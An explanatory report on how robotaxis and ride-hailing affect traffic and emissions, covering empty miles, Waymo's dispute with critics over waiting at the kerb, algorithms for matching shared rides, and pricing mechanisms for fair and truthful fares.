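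On those numbers, ride-hailing accounted for about a quarter of all the delay in 2016 and nearly two thirds of the increase. The county's transportation authority, as reported by METRO Magazine, also attributes about 25% of total congestion to ride-hailing, but only 51% of the increase in delay. Researchers from the same authority worked on both estimates, so their agreement on the first figure is weaker confirmation than it appears. The figures for the increase probably differ because each calculation has its own way of dividing up delay that several kinds of growth caused together. On a crowded road, each group of cars, such as ride-hail cars or new residents' cars, adds more delay because the other is there too.

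Uber and Lyft had said they would reduce congestion, but Erhardt and colleagues tested that claim and found the opposite. Their result is a warning about robotaxis rather than a forecast, because the cars they studied had human drivers and there were many more of them than Waymo has in the city today.

No one has published a comparable estimate for robotaxis in San Francisco, and recent traffic figures are weak evidence of their effect. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) reports that speeds were 4% to 6% lower on freeways and main streets in spring 2025 than a year before, and 6% to 7% lower on downtown main streets. Robotaxis multiplied over the same period, but the city was also still recovering from the pandemic. Midweek traffic counts rose 5% between 2023 and 2025 but were still below their 2019 level. Average bus speeds did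 not change over those two years.

According to Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not in the Vision Zero Toolbox* (2026), the authority considers it reasonable to expect, based on what happened with ride-hailing, that robotaxis are adding miles to the city's roads. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, has one small piece of direct evidence on buses. It found that public transport travel times were virtually the same in July and October 2025, before and after the start of a scheme that gives Waymo's cars street access at set hours. However, the scheme keeps the cars out during the morning and evening rush, when they would do the most harm.

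### The trips that robotaxis replace

Abdelhalim's figures allow a rough estimate of how much traffic a robotaxi trip adds, depending on the kind of trip it replaces. The average robotaxi trip covered about 3.4 miles with a passenger and 2.9 without, or 6.3 in all. The table compares that total with the alternatives, on the assumption that the bus would have run anyway.

| What the robotaxi trip replaces | Miles driven before | Miles driven by the robotaxi | Miles added |
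|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, train, walk or staying at home | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Drive in a private car | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| Human-driven ride-hail trip, 40% empty | 5.6 | 6.3 | 0.7 |

Every row is positive. Even a rider who leaves a private car at home adds nearly three miles of driving, minus whatever they would have driven looking for parking. To reduce traffic, a robotaxi fleet would need to drive far fewer empty miles than it does now, or pool its riders.

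There is no public data on the mix of trips that Waymo's cars replace. Streetsblog NYC reports that the company offered no proof, when making its case in New York, that it gets people out of their own cars. The street-safety group Open Plans warns in *Robotaxis in NYC* that robotaxis could draw riders from public transport. This is plausible in a city where most people walk or take the bus or subway, but it is a prediction.

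If robotaxis drew many passengers away from public transport, the added traffic delay could be severe. *Estimating road traffic impacts of commute mode shifts* models the effect on American roads if some of the people who commute by public transport or carpool drove alone instead. If a quarter of them switched, delay in the San Francisco area would rise by 10.58 minutes per commuter, the largest increase among the 15 metropolitan areas with the highest total costs. Delay increases most in large areas where many people use public transport. The model isn't about robotaxis, but it suggests why losing a bus passenger to one matters more in San Francisco than in a city with few buses.

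### Emissions

Waymo's cars are electric, but empty driving offsets part of their emissions advantage. If a share u of a fleet's miles is empty, each mile with a passenger requires 1/(1 − u) miles of driving, or 1.92 miles at the third-quarter figure of 47.9%. Replacing a petrol car trip with an electric robotaxi trip therefore reduces emissions only if the robotaxi emits less than about 52% as much per mile, counting the power stations that charge it. With 41.1% of miles empty, the threshold is 59%. Replacing a trip in an equally efficient electric private car can't reduce emissions, however little the robotaxi drives empty, unless it pools riders. If the robotaxi replaces a trip on a bus that would run anyway, nearly all its emissions are additional.

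Chris Kucera, a climate and transport advocate in San Francisco, points out that even electric cars shed polluting particles from their brakes and tyres, and every empty mile adds more.

Simulated results can be much better than this. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* models New York and finds that central control of the ride-hailing fleet cuts traffic volume by 10% and raises average speed by 4%. The gain comes partly from better matching and partly from parking idle cars when demand is low instead of letting them cruise. California's fleet is already centrally controlled but still drives nearly half its miles empty. The simulated fleet may be better run or larger, but it also needs places for idle cars to park.

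Gurumurthy (2020) simulated shared driverless cars in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul region and found that they generated 13% more vehicle miles. When the cars pooled riders, the fleet's miles fell by 17% on average and its empty miles by 26%. Pooling therefore seems able to offset much of the extra driving if enough people are willing to share rides.

### Waiting at the kerb

Between rides, a robotaxi can park, return to a depot or keep driving. Researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated a ban on robotaxis waiting at the kerb between rides in San Francisco, using a fleet of 1,700 cars that served 68,000 trips a day. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, told Hubbard (*The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*, 2026) that the ban raised the fleet's total mileage by 60%.

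With the ban, the cars drove 564,650 kilometres a day, so without it they must have driven about 353,000. That is a cut of 37%, although people sometimes quote it as 60%. Waymo claims that kerb waiting reduces *empty* miles by more than 60%, which can be consistent with a 37% cut in total distance because the passenger miles don't change.

The size of the effect depends heavily on what the idle cars do instead. In the simulation, the software sent them on short "fake" trips around the areas where it expected demand. An operator that paid for each of those miles might find more off-street parking or keep fewer cars on the road. Hyland says a ban limited to well-chosen places had a much smaller but still harmful effect. The simulation didn't include congestion, so it doesn't estimate how much time other drivers would lose.

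Waymo approached the researchers and designed the study's experiments with them, but Hyland says the researchers made the final choices, used no Waymo data and didn't rerun anything at the company's request. He also says the direction of the result was fairly obvious in advance, which is a fair defence of the study, since cars that can't stop will drive more. A sceptic has more reason to doubt the size of the effect.

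### The dispute over empty miles

The argument between Waymo and its critics became most intense over New York, where the company wants to operate. In *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* (July 2026), Open Plans and transport researchers at Hunter College calculated that Waymo's cars in California drive 0.71 empty miles for each passenger mile, while Uber, Lyft and similar services in New York drive 0.49. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) reports that replacing those services with Waymo's would mean 14.8% more driving for the same passenger miles (1.71 divided by 1.49). If 2,000 robotaxis replaced no existing trips, they would add 293,800 miles of driving a day.

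Scarce parking could add to the empty miles. The researchers estimate that robotaxis in California spend 58% of their empty time parked. If crowded kerbs cut that share to 25% in New York, robotaxis there would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

Arielle Fleisher, who manages policy research at Waymo, replied on 13 August in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026). She accepts that about 40% of ride-hailing miles are empty and that the share is similar for robotaxi fleets. But she argues that California's experience does not apply to New York, because in a denser city the next passenger is closer. She adds that Waymo, unlike Uber, pays for each empty mile itself, and so wants to reduce them as much as cities do. She proposes letting the cars wait at the kerb under clear permits. She says Waymo already limits itself to one waiting car on each side of a block and prefers off-street parking.

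The point about density is reasonable, but it applies best to the drive to a pickup, the part of Waymo's empty mileage that shrank as the service grew. The miles that jumped in 2026 were those with no ride assigned, and a dense city wouldn't obviously reduce them. The length of the drive to a pickup also depends on the density of a company's own customers and cars. Waymo's spokesman told Streetsblog USA that its fleet would be only a fraction of New York's, which has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. A small fleet in a big city may find its next customer further away than Uber does.

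Kucera (2026) answered Fleisher five days later in *Op-Ed*. His main complaint is that the kerb study, which Waymo funded, compares present practice with a ban that San Francisco doesn't have. Robotaxis may already wait wherever other cars may park, if they obey the same rules and pay the same fees, but they lack free space. Kucera suspects that Waymo wants spaces reserved for its fleet, and notes that Fleisher never says whether it would pay for them. He would charge for them, because a modest fee is probably still cheaper for the operator than driving around empty, so the city could collect the money and still get most of the reduction in miles. He also asks why the discussion leaves out having fewer robotaxis, which he considers the simplest way to cut their miles.

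He is unconvinced by Fleisher's claim that a waiting space for robotaxis could bring local shops eight to ten times as many potential customers as one for private cars. The claim is based on how many vehicles use the space, but a robotaxi may park outside a bakery only because that was the nearest gap, then leave to collect someone half a mile away.

Fleisher's claim that Waymo wants what cities want is harder to judge. It is right about pointless miles, but many empty miles are useful to the operator. Suppose that moving a car one mile costs the operator 60 cents and raises the car's expected earnings by 80 cents, because a rider is more likely to be nearby. The operator will move it. If the mile also costs other road users 50 cents in delay, the total cost is $1.10. That exceeds the 80 cents, even if the 80 cents reflects a real benefit to riders, so the city would rather the car stayed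 where it was. Waymo paid for all the empty miles it drove last summer, and presumably thought most of them were worth the money. The operator would leave the car parked if its own cost rose by more than 20 cents a mile, through a road charge for instance, or if the extra earnings fell by that much.

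## Finding riders who can share a car

An operator can also cut a fleet's miles by having riders share cars. The dispatch system has to find people going the same way at about the same time, then decide whether to pair them or wait for a better match.

### The graph of shareable trips

A common method comes from *Quantifying the benefits of vehicle pooling with shareability networks* (Santi, Resta and colleagues, 2013), which studied more than 150 million taxi trips made in Manhattan in 2011. The method represents each trip as a point and connects two points if one taxi could carry both parties together. The shared route must be shorter than the two separate trips combined, and the parties must ride together for part of it. Sharing may delay each party's pickup and drop-off by no more than a set time, so the same limit covers both waiting and detours.

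The software then pairs trips so that each has at most one partner. The best pairing depends on the objective. Suppose only three pairings of trips A, B, C and D are possible: A with B, which saves one mile of driving, B with C, which saves five, and C with D, which saves one. To share as many trips as possible, the software pairs A with B and C with D, which saves two miles. To save as much driving as possible, it pairs B with C and sends A and D alone, which saves five.

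If every trip were known in advance, nearly all could be shared with delays of no more than two minutes. A real dispatcher doesn't know who will book next, so Santi and colleagues also tested a version that paired only trips starting within a minute of each other. With a one-minute delay limit, the proportion of trips shared fell from 94.5% to under 30%. With a five-minute limit, nearly every trip could be shared again, and the fleet spent 32% less time carrying passengers, compared with 40% less when every trip was known in advance.

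Pooling in this model leaves empty driving unchanged, so the 32% saving applies only to driving with passengers. New York's taxis had passengers for about 75% of their working time, which makes the saving 24% of the total. For a fleet that drives nearly half its miles empty, as Waymo's does in California, the same calculation gives about 17%.

Letting a third trip share each car made little difference until the delay limit passed two and a half minutes. With a five-minute limit, it raised the proportion of taxi trips saved from about 50% to 60%. All these figures assume that every passenger is willing to share.

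### When to turn down a match

Batching on its own can't pair someone with a rider who books after the car has left. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides*, illustrate the problem with three riders on a straight road. With invented distances, it works like this:

- Carla is going from mile 0 to mile 10, and has waited as long as the operator allows.
- Dev has just booked a trip from mile 1 to mile 4.
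- Eva may book a trip from mile 2 to mile 10 in three minutes' time.

Each car has room for two riders. If the software matches Carla with Dev, their car is full when it passes Eva, and she needs a separate car. If Carla and Dev travel separately, Carla's car can pick up Eva on the way.

| Decision when Dev books | Total miles if Eva books | Total miles if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Match Carla with Dev | 18 | 10 |
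| Send them separately | 13 | 13 |

Turning down the first match saves five miles if Eva books and wastes three if she doesn't, so it is worth doing if the chance that she books is above three in eight. Recalculating the matches later doesn't help, because by the time Dev gets out at mile 4, the car has already passed Eva.

### Matching during the trip

Much of the research covers only pre-trip matching, in which the software stops looking for a partner once the car sets off. Uber's app also makes on-trip matches, which add a second rider to a car that left with one. Chances for these matches disappear as the car moves. Once Carla has passed mile 2, her car would have to turn back to pick up Eva.

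Shen and colleagues model both kinds of matching as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe repeated choices under uncertainty. The state records every unmatched rider, with the time she has left to wait or the distance she has travelled. When a rider requests a trip, the software quotes a price. If she accepts, the software either matches her with another rider or leaves her unmatched for now. The objective is to maximize the operator's long-run average profit, calculated as fares minus a fixed cost per mile.

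There are far too many possible states to solve this exactly. The researchers therefore approximate the riders as steady flows and use the result to estimate what it will cost to leave each rider unmatched, allowing for matches she might still get. The software makes a match if

cost of the shared trip ≤ expected cost of leaving the new rider unmatched + expected cost of leaving the other rider unmatched

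If Eva has a 50% chance of booking, leaving Carla unmatched means driving an expected 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 miles, and sending Dev alone takes 3, for a total of 9. The shared trip would take 10 miles, so the software doesn't assign it.

The researchers tested this rule on Chicago ride-hailing records from autumn 2019, using Monday-morning trips whose riders had agreed to share. They compared it with two kinds of batching, both of which also allowed on-trip matches. Simple batching makes the best pairs from the riders already in the system. Forecast batching also draws 40 random samples of the requests that might arrive in roughly the next eight minutes, and chooses the pairs that do best on average across those samples.

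These are the results with a one-minute wait and a driving cost of $0.70 a mile:

| Method | Profit per minute | Requests matched | Driving saved, compared with solo trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple batching | $4.91 | 70.4% | 16.5% |
| Forecast batching | $5.47 | 66.0% | 19.2% |
| New rule | $5.75 | 65.2% | 20.6% |
| New rule, pre-trip matches only | $4.87 | 52.6% | 15.7% |

Simple batching matched the most riders but saved less driving than either method that looked ahead, because it accepted poor matches for riders who could have had better ones later.

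Allowing on-trip matches raised profit by 18% but lowered the average quoted price by only about 1%, from 77.7 to 76.7 cents a mile. The operator could instead use the gain to shorten riders' waits, since it earned nearly as much from on-trip matching with a one-minute wait as from pre-trip matching with a two-minute wait.

On-trip matching helped most outside the centre, where riders are fewer and their trips longer. With pre-trip matching alone, 46.8% of downtown requests were paired with another downtown request, while 35.2% of requests from outside downtown were paired with each other. Adding on-trip matches at the same prices raised the driving saved from 12.8% to 18.5% in the outskirts, but only from 23.4% to 24.7% downtown. Recalculating the prices lowered fares in the outskirts and raised them slightly in parts of downtown. A higher downtown fare discourages some pairings between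 downtown riders and leaves more of them free to join cars arriving from further out.

At a driving cost of $1.10 a mile, pre-trip matching with a one-minute wait was so unprofitable that the simulated operator served nobody. With on-trip matching, it served about 1.1 requests a minute. On-trip matching made the service viable, but it also added to the miles the fleet drove.

The profits and prices are less certain than the ranking of the methods. Shen and colleagues assumed that riders would pay anything from nothing to $1 a mile, with every amount equally likely, and that a car was always available nearby. The simulation also leaves out miles driven without passengers.

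### Why density matters

Riders who agree to share aren't always matched with someone, as Liu, Devunuri and colleagues (2023) point out, and those who are matched usually have a longer and less predictable trip. In Toronto, riders chose pooling for 15% of ride-hailing trips, and 52% of those were matched, so about 8% of all ride-hailing trips were shared, according to UTTRI's *Mischa Young on the true cost of ridesharing*, a summary of a 2020 study by Young, Farber and Palm. Pooled trips took 3.6 minutes longer on average than comparable solo ones.

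The study, as cited by Shen and colleagues, found a match rate of 62% downtown and 39% in outlying areas. Riders outside the centre can also lose more time when they are matched. *A timely detour*, which gives preliminary results from Toronto, reports that matches there often cause sizeable delays.

A calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose compatible riders book at random times, on average every two minutes downtown and every ten minutes in a suburb. Someone who waits two minutes has a 63% chance of finding a partner downtown and an 18% chance in the suburb. If the suburban rider's car can also accept a match during its first ten minutes on the road, the chance rises to 70%.

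Larger services also find matches more easily. Molkenthin and colleagues simulated fleets of different sizes, raising the number of requests in proportion so that each vehicle had the same load. For large fleets under heavy load, the average time from booking to arrival is approximately

direct travel time × (1 + H/B)

where B is the number of vehicles and H is the fleet size at which a trip takes twice the direct time. A 12-minute trip takes 24 minutes with H vehicles, 18 with twice as many, and about 13 with ten times as many. H is smaller where many journeys follow the same roads, and larger where the shortest routes rarely overlap. The formula doesn't hold for a fleet so large that it creates most of the city's traffic.

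Santi and colleagues were more optimistic about sparse cities. They removed taxis at random from the New York data and found that most trips remained shareable at much lower densities. But their test assumed the software knew all the trips in advance, and knowing them helps most when partners are rare. *Scaling Law of Urban Ride Sharing* (2016) applied the same method to San Francisco, Singapore and Vienna, and found that the proportion of trips with no possible partner predicted well how much sharing a city could achieve. In New York, with a five-minute delay limit, a typical shareable trip had about 250 possible partners.

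### Uber's and Lyft's shared rides

*Case—Calyber*, a business-school case about an invented company, includes a history of the shared rides that Uber and Lyft launched in San Francisco within a day of each other in 2014. Uber kept its fares low to attract riders, at one point charging a flat $5, but reportedly matched only 8% of them. The rest rode alone at the low fare, and the company lost $1 million a week. Better software raised the match rate to almost 25% within months, but that was still not enough to break even. Uber then raised its prices and lost 22% of the riders. Pooling needs low fares to attract enough riders to match, but those fares lose money unless enough riders are matched.

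Within a few years, shared rides made up 20% to 30% of all trips on Uber and Lyft, and in 2018 Lyft set a target of 50% by the end of 2020. The pandemic stopped shared rides, which Lyft brought back in 2021 and Uber in 2022. In Toronto, Montreal and Vancouver, Uber offered riders who chose the new version, UberX Share, up to 20% off the fare upfront. Elsewhere it added a further discount for riders who were matched.

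Lyft gave up on shared trips again in May 2023. Its new chief executive, David Risher, said in an interview that they "take people out of their way" (Fortune, 2023). Two years later the company was testing them at eight American airports (Lung, 2025, *Lyft revives pooled rides at airports in push for cheaper trips*). Airports are an obvious place to try because so many people leave from the same spot.

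Uber and Lyft now sell seats in vans that run between fixed stops. Uber started a shuttle between Midtown Manhattan and LaGuardia airport in October 2024 at $18 a seat, and added a commuter service called Route Share in 2025. It still offers UberX Share, but only in selected large cities. Lyft began introducing its own airport shuttle in New York, Boston, Las Vegas and Seattle on 2 December 2026, according to *Lyft's CEO thinks shared rides are 'a stupid idea'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Its vans seat up to 14, and a seat from Grand Central Terminal to LaGuardia costs $19.44. Riders book ahead and come to the stop, so the software no longer has to find people whose routes overlap.

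Risher told Lichtenberg that drivers had hated the detours. Robotaxis would remove that objection but not the riders' dislike of detours, which was the reason Risher gave in 2023.

### Matches and miles

A high match rate doesn't show that pooling has reduced traffic. A fleet can match more riders yet save less driving, as happened in the Chicago simulation. The match rate also doesn't measure how riders would have travelled without the cheap fare.

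Waymo's averages in California from 2023 to 2025 give a rough idea of how much matching riders matters. A solo trip took 6.3 miles of driving, including 2.9 empty miles. If one car can serve two such riders by driving one extra mile with passengers aboard and no extra empty miles, the pair needs 7.3 miles, or 3.65 each. Each matched rider then saves 2.65 miles compared with a solo robotaxi trip, while an unmatched rider saves nothing.

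If a proportion m of pooled bookings are matched, the average booking requires 6.3 − 2.65m miles of driving. Suppose a proportion q of the riders who make these bookings would otherwise have walked, stayed at home or taken a bus that runs anyway, and the rest would have booked a solo robotaxi. Pooling then replaces 6.3(1 − q) miles of driving per booking, so it reduces total driving only if q is less than about 0.42m.

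| Match rate | Pooling adds miles if more than this share would not have used a car |
|---|---|
| 8% (Uber's early rate in San Francisco) | 3% |
| 39% (outlying Toronto) | 16% |
| 62% (downtown Toronto) | 26% |
| 100% | 42% |

The comparison with private cars is worse, because even a matched rider accounts for 3.65 miles of driving, versus 3.4 in a private car. The fleet would need to carry a third rider or cut its empty miles to drive less than private cars do.

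*A timely detour* found that pooling in Toronto reduced vehicle-kilometres, but only compared with equivalent solo ride-hailing trips, so the finding doesn't account for passengers who switched from the bus. *High Emissions and Low Pay* (Slee, 2023), a critique of Uber, argues that the company's cars are fullest in central Toronto, where public transport is already good, and so draw people away from it. Slee also estimates that cutting waits by one minute puts another 1,600 vehicles on the city's roads.

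Some riders have no good alternative. Young, Allen and Farber (2020), in *Measuring when Uber behaves as a substitute or supplement to transit*, found that 27% of Toronto's ride-hailing trips, pooled or not, would have taken at least half an hour longer by public transport. Pooling is least likely to draw passengers from buses where bus service is poor, but those places often have too few riders for pre-trip matching to work well. On-trip matching may therefore be worth more to a city than its effect on the operator's profit suggests, provided the new riders would otherwise have travelled alone by car.

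## Fares that make sharing worthwhile and honest

A dispatch system can calculate how many minutes a shared trip adds for each rider, but not how much each rider minds them. One person would give up ten minutes to save $2, while another who has a train to catch or dislikes riding with strangers wouldn't do it for $20. Riders could report their preferences in the app, but they would have a reason to exaggerate, because claiming to be in a hurry makes them less likely to get the detour. If many riders do this, the software will find few trips worth pairing, even among people who would happily have shared.

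Economists use the word mechanism for a rule that turns people's reports into assignments and payments. A good mechanism for pooling would have four properties:

- **Truthfulness:** no rider can gain by misreporting, whatever the other riders report.
- **Voluntary participation:** no rider ends up worse off than with the best alternative, such as a solo taxi or staying at home.
- **Efficiency:** the assignment gives the largest possible total of riders' values minus the costs of serving them.
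- **Budget balance:** riders' payments cover the cost of the rides.

### Two riders and a $14 car

Suppose Fay and Gus each value a trip at $9. A solo car costs $10 and a shared car costs $14 in total. Neither would pay for a solo car, but together they value the shared one at $18, so sharing creates $4 of value.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism charges each rider the net cost she imposes on everyone else. Without Fay, Gus stays at home and no car runs, so the net benefit to everyone else is zero. With her, Gus gets a trip worth $9 and the car costs $14, so the net benefit is −$5. Fay therefore pays $5. Gus also pays $5 by the same calculation, which leaves the fares $4 short of the car's cost.

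This fare does make honest reporting a rider's best choice. Fay's report of what the trip is worth to her decides whether she travels, but not what she pays. She pays $5 whether she reports $6 or $9, and if she reports less than $5 she loses the trip. If the trip were worth only $4 to her, reporting $9 would make her pay $5 for it.

No other pricing formula could avoid the loss. In a truthful mechanism, Fay's price can't depend on her own report, or she would choose whichever report made it lowest. If Gus values the ride at $9, sharing is efficient whenever Fay values it at $5 or more. A price of $6.50 would turn her away if she valued it at $6, even though the pair's combined value of $15 would exceed the car's $14 cost. An efficient mechanism can therefore charge her no more than $5, and the same goes for Gus, so it can't collect the full $14.

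Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general result of this kind in 1983 for one buyer and one seller. They showed that no mechanism can have all four properties if each person knows only their own value, the two values are drawn independently from continuous ranges that overlap, and nobody else puts in money. Iwase, Stein and Gerding (2021), in *A Polynomial-time, Truthful, Individually Rational and Budget Balanced Ridesharing Mechanism*, apply the theorem to pooled rides and conclude that a designer can achieve at most three of the four.

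The uncertainty about whether sharing is worthwhile is essential. If the operator knew that every rider valued the trip at $7 or more, a fare of $7 each would have all four properties. Otherwise the designer has to give one up:

| Rule | What Fay and Gus each pay | Property it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | $5 | Budget balance |
| Fixed fare of $7 | $7 | Efficiency |
| Split the $14 in proportion to reported values | $7 if both are honest | Truthfulness |
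| VCG, plus $3 from everyone who books, with or without a ride | $8 | Voluntary participation |

The fixed fare of $7 fails when one rider values the trip at $12 and the other at $5. Sharing would create $3 of value, while a solo car for the first rider creates only $2. But the second rider refuses to pay $7, so the first travels alone.

The proportional split rewards understatement. If Fay reports $5.50 and Gus honestly reports $9, the car still runs and she pays only $5.31. If both report $5.50, the total falls short of $14 and neither gets a trip.

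VCG payments can leave a large part of the cost uncovered. In this example, if both riders value the ride at less than $10, the loss equals all the value that sharing creates. In small simulations by Iwase and colleagues, VCG payments recovered only 52% of the fuel cost on average. They also give a case in which VCG collects nothing, because two riders make the same trip in one car and neither changes the car's route or the other's journey.

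### Placing riders one at a time

VCG also requires a lot of computation. The dispatcher must find the best possible assignment, which is very hard for large pooled fleets, and then solve the problem again with each rider removed in turn. Iwase and colleagues instead assign riders one at a time. Their method runs in polynomial time, meaning the computation doesn't grow exponentially with the number of riders.

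The obvious way to do this is to place whichever rider adds the least cost next, but that rule isn't truthful. A rider with a low value of time looks cheap to serve, so the software places her early, while the fast trips are still available. In one of the paper's examples, a rider gets a quicker trip by reporting a value of time of 1 instead of 3. The finished mechanism avoids this in six steps:

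1. Riders report their value of time, perhaps with a slider in the app. The software already has their pickup points and destinations.
2. The software calculates a base fare for each rider from the trips requested and an upper limit on the fleet's fuel cost. The rider's own report doesn't affect it.
3. It checks the slowest trip each rider could get, the one that follows a report of zero. If that trip plus the base fare could be worse than a taxi for someone with the highest value of time the system allows, the rider gets a taxi. The check repeats until everyone left passes.
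4. It ranks the remaining riders by reported value of time, highest first.
5. In that order, each rider gets the fastest trip still possible without changing the trips of those already placed.
6. Each rider pays the base fare, plus a charge for the time gained by being ahead of others.

The charge in the last step keeps the reports honest. Suppose Maya reports 60 cents a minute, and the two other riders report 40 and 20 cents. Her trip takes 10 minutes if she is first, 14 if she is second and 20 if she is last. The software bases her charge on the time she would lose by moving down the order. She would lose four minutes if her report fell below 40 cents and another six if it fell below 20 cents, so she pays 4 × $0.40 + 6 × $0.20 = $2.80.

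| Maya's place | Charge above the base fare | Charge plus time, if a minute is worth 60 cents to her | Charge plus time, if it is worth 30 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2.80 | $8.80 | $5.80 |
| Second | $1.20 | $9.60 | $5.40 |
| Last | none | $12.00 | $6.00 |

She does best in first place at 60 cents a minute and in second place at 30 cents, and she would get the best place in each case by reporting honestly.

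Under the mechanism, the sum of riders' time, fuel and taxi costs averaged 8.6% above the lowest possible, or 4.5% when taxis were cheap and more riders took them. The researchers could calculate the lowest possible sum only for tiny cases, with three riders and two vehicles on random road networks of four junctions, and they have no proof that the gap stays small in a city. A simplified version took just under 14 minutes to handle 40 riders on 16 processor cores. That is too slow for someone waiting at the kerb, but nearly all the time went into setting up the calculations, which better code could speed up.

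"Budget balanced" is also a modest claim here, because the payments cover fuel but not the cars, their maintenance or the remote staff. Even covering fuel depends on a good estimate of the upper limit on fuel. The fares encourage riders to be honest only about how much they value their time. A rider who dislikes strangers or has a fixed deadline can't report this, and might exaggerate her value of time instead.

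Iwase and colleagues also adapted VCG by counting each car's fuel cost again for every rider aboard, which raises the payments enough to cover the fuel. This version came closer to the optimum, at 6.4% above it, but required an exhaustive search. The proof assumes cars that can drive without riders, so the mechanism suits robotaxis better than carpools. *Budget-balanced and strategy-proof auctions for multi-passenger ridesharing* (2020) proposes auctions that cover their costs even when drivers make detours. An earlier VCG auction with minimum prices did so only without detours.

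### Splitting the cost of a ride

An operator can avoid asking about values by publishing a rule for splitting the cost of a shared ride and letting riders accept or refuse partners. The important question is then whether riders who look only at their own fares will form the groups with the lowest total cost.

*Decentralized Ride-Sharing and Vehicle-Pooling Based on Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Chau, Shen and Zhou, 2020) compares four rules for splitting a fare between two riders. They can pay half each, pay in proportion to their solo fares, save equal amounts compared with riding alone, or pay by segment, with each rider paying in full for the stretches travelled alone and half for the shared stretch.

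In their example, with costs read as dollars, Ida and Jon each have a solo fare of $4.00, and Kim and Leo each have a solo fare of $4.90. A shared car costs $6.50 for Ida and Jon, $7.00 for Ida and Kim, and $7.00 for Jon and Leo. The cheapest plan pairs Ida with Kim and Jon with Leo, for a total of $14.00.

| Rule | Ida's fare with Jon | Ida's fare with Kim | Kim's fare with Ida | Total cost of the pairs that form |
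|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | $3.25 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $16.30 |
| By segment | $3.25 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $16.30 |
| Proportional | $3.25 | $3.15 | $3.85 | $14.00 |
| Equal savings | $3.25 | $3.05 | $3.95 | $14.00 |

If riders split the fare equally, Ida and Jon prefer each other, so Kim and Leo ride alone. If they split it by segment, Ida wants to ride with Kim, but Kim refuses because she would pay more than her solo fare. Under the other two rules, everyone ends up with the cheapest plan.

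Chau and colleagues prove that under any of the four rules, the riders' own choices can cost up to 50% more than the optimum. On New York taxi trips from 2013, the excess was at most about 20% and was largest with equal halves. In one Saturday lunch hour, 27% to 30% of riders found no partner under equal halves or segments, against 22% to 23% under the other two rules and 14% in the optimum. The cost calculation includes the car but not the riders' extra time.

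Fielbaum, Kucharski and colleagues (2021), in *How to split the costs among travellers sharing a ride?*, include that time. In part of their example, a car takes one rider on an 8-minute trip and passes the door of a second rider, who is 6 minutes from the same destination and has waited 2 minutes. If each minute of a rider's time costs $1 and the car costs $7 plus $1 a minute, the total is $31, of which the car accounts for $15. They propose three ways to set the fares:

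| Rule | First rider's fare | Second rider's fare |
|---|---|---|
| Each bears the cost she adds to the group | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| Total costs, including time, are proportional to those of riding alone | $8.98 | $6.02 |
| Costs depend on the cheapest subgroup each could form | $7.50 | $7.50 |

The first rule charges the second rider nothing because she causes no detour and delays nobody. It recovers only $4 of the car's $15 cost, for much the same reason VCG lost money on Fay and Gus. The other two rules always cover the cost.

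Each rule makes the optimum stable against a different kind of defection. Under the first, no rider can gain by moving to another group that would accept her. Under the second, no rider can gain by leaving to ride alone, and there are no two groups whose riders would all want to merge. The third also prevents part of a group from gaining by breaking away.

In a simulation of 400 travellers leaving within ten minutes in Amsterdam, the choice among these three rules made little difference to total cost. If the operator proposed the groups, riders could settle on an arrangement within 0.6% of the optimum under any of the rules. Without a proposal, they could end up with costs as much as 22% higher, because an arrangement in which everyone rides alone can also be stable. Compared with solo rides, the best plan used 31% fewer vehicle-hours but 39% more passenger-hours.

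The first rule recovered only 81% to 82% of total costs. That total includes the riders' own time, which they bear anyway, so the fares covered an even smaller share of the operator's costs. The first rule was also the least equal, leaving some riders with more than twice the cost of their favourite option. The second rule was the most equal. These results apply to an operator that wants the lowest total cost, and Fielbaum and colleagues acknowledge that a company seeking profit would need a different model.

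### Fares fitted to each rider

A profit-seeking company may prefer to learn what fare each rider will accept. Bujak and Kucharski (2024), in *Balancing Profit and Traveller Acceptance in Ride-Pooling Personalised Fares*, argue that individual fares can help the whole system if the operator accounts for the chance that riders will refuse them. The software offers low fares for efficient combinations and high shared fares for trips that are hard to combine, which steers those riders towards private rides.

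In that design the operator knows only how values of time vary across the population. Bujak and Kucharski (2025), in *Adaptive Optimisation of Ride-Pooling Personalised Fares in a Stochastic Framework*, add a way to learn about individuals from the offers they accept and reject. A rider in their model accepts a shared trip if

discount × solo fare ≥ value of time × (discomfort factor × shared trip time − solo trip time)

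where shared trip time includes any wait for pickup, and the discomfort factor is 1.148 for two riders. Take a $15 trip that lasts 12 minutes alone and 18 minutes shared. A rider who values time at $7.78 an hour accepts a discount of 7.5%, but one who values it at $26.25 an hour needs 25%. These are the averages of the lowest and highest of the four groups in the simulation.

The operator starts with each group's share of the population as the odds that a rider belongs to it, then updates those odds after each decision she makes. Suppose 24% of riders belong to the highest group, and 10% of them would accept an offer, compared with 70% of everyone else. If a rider rejects it, the chance that she belongs to the highest group rises to 49%. If she then rejects a similar offer, it rises to 74%.

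Bujak and Kucharski simulated 20 days of commuting by up to 300 people in Manhattan. At first the software offered large discounts to avoid driving customers away. By the later days most discounts were between 5% and 10%, and riders accepted about 90% of the shared rides. Profit on the last day was more than twice what a flat 20% discount had earned on the first day. Much of that gain came from extra demand, which depends on an assumed formula for customer loyalty.

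Comparing the policies on the first day's requests removes the effect of that growth:

| Policy | Profit, compared with a flat 20% discount | Driving distance saved, compared with a flat 20% discount | Average improvement in riders' likelihood of using the service again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 20% discount | – | – | 4.7% |
| Personal fares, before learning | +4% | −28% | 4.0% |
| Personal fares, after learning | +15% | +19% | 2.2% |

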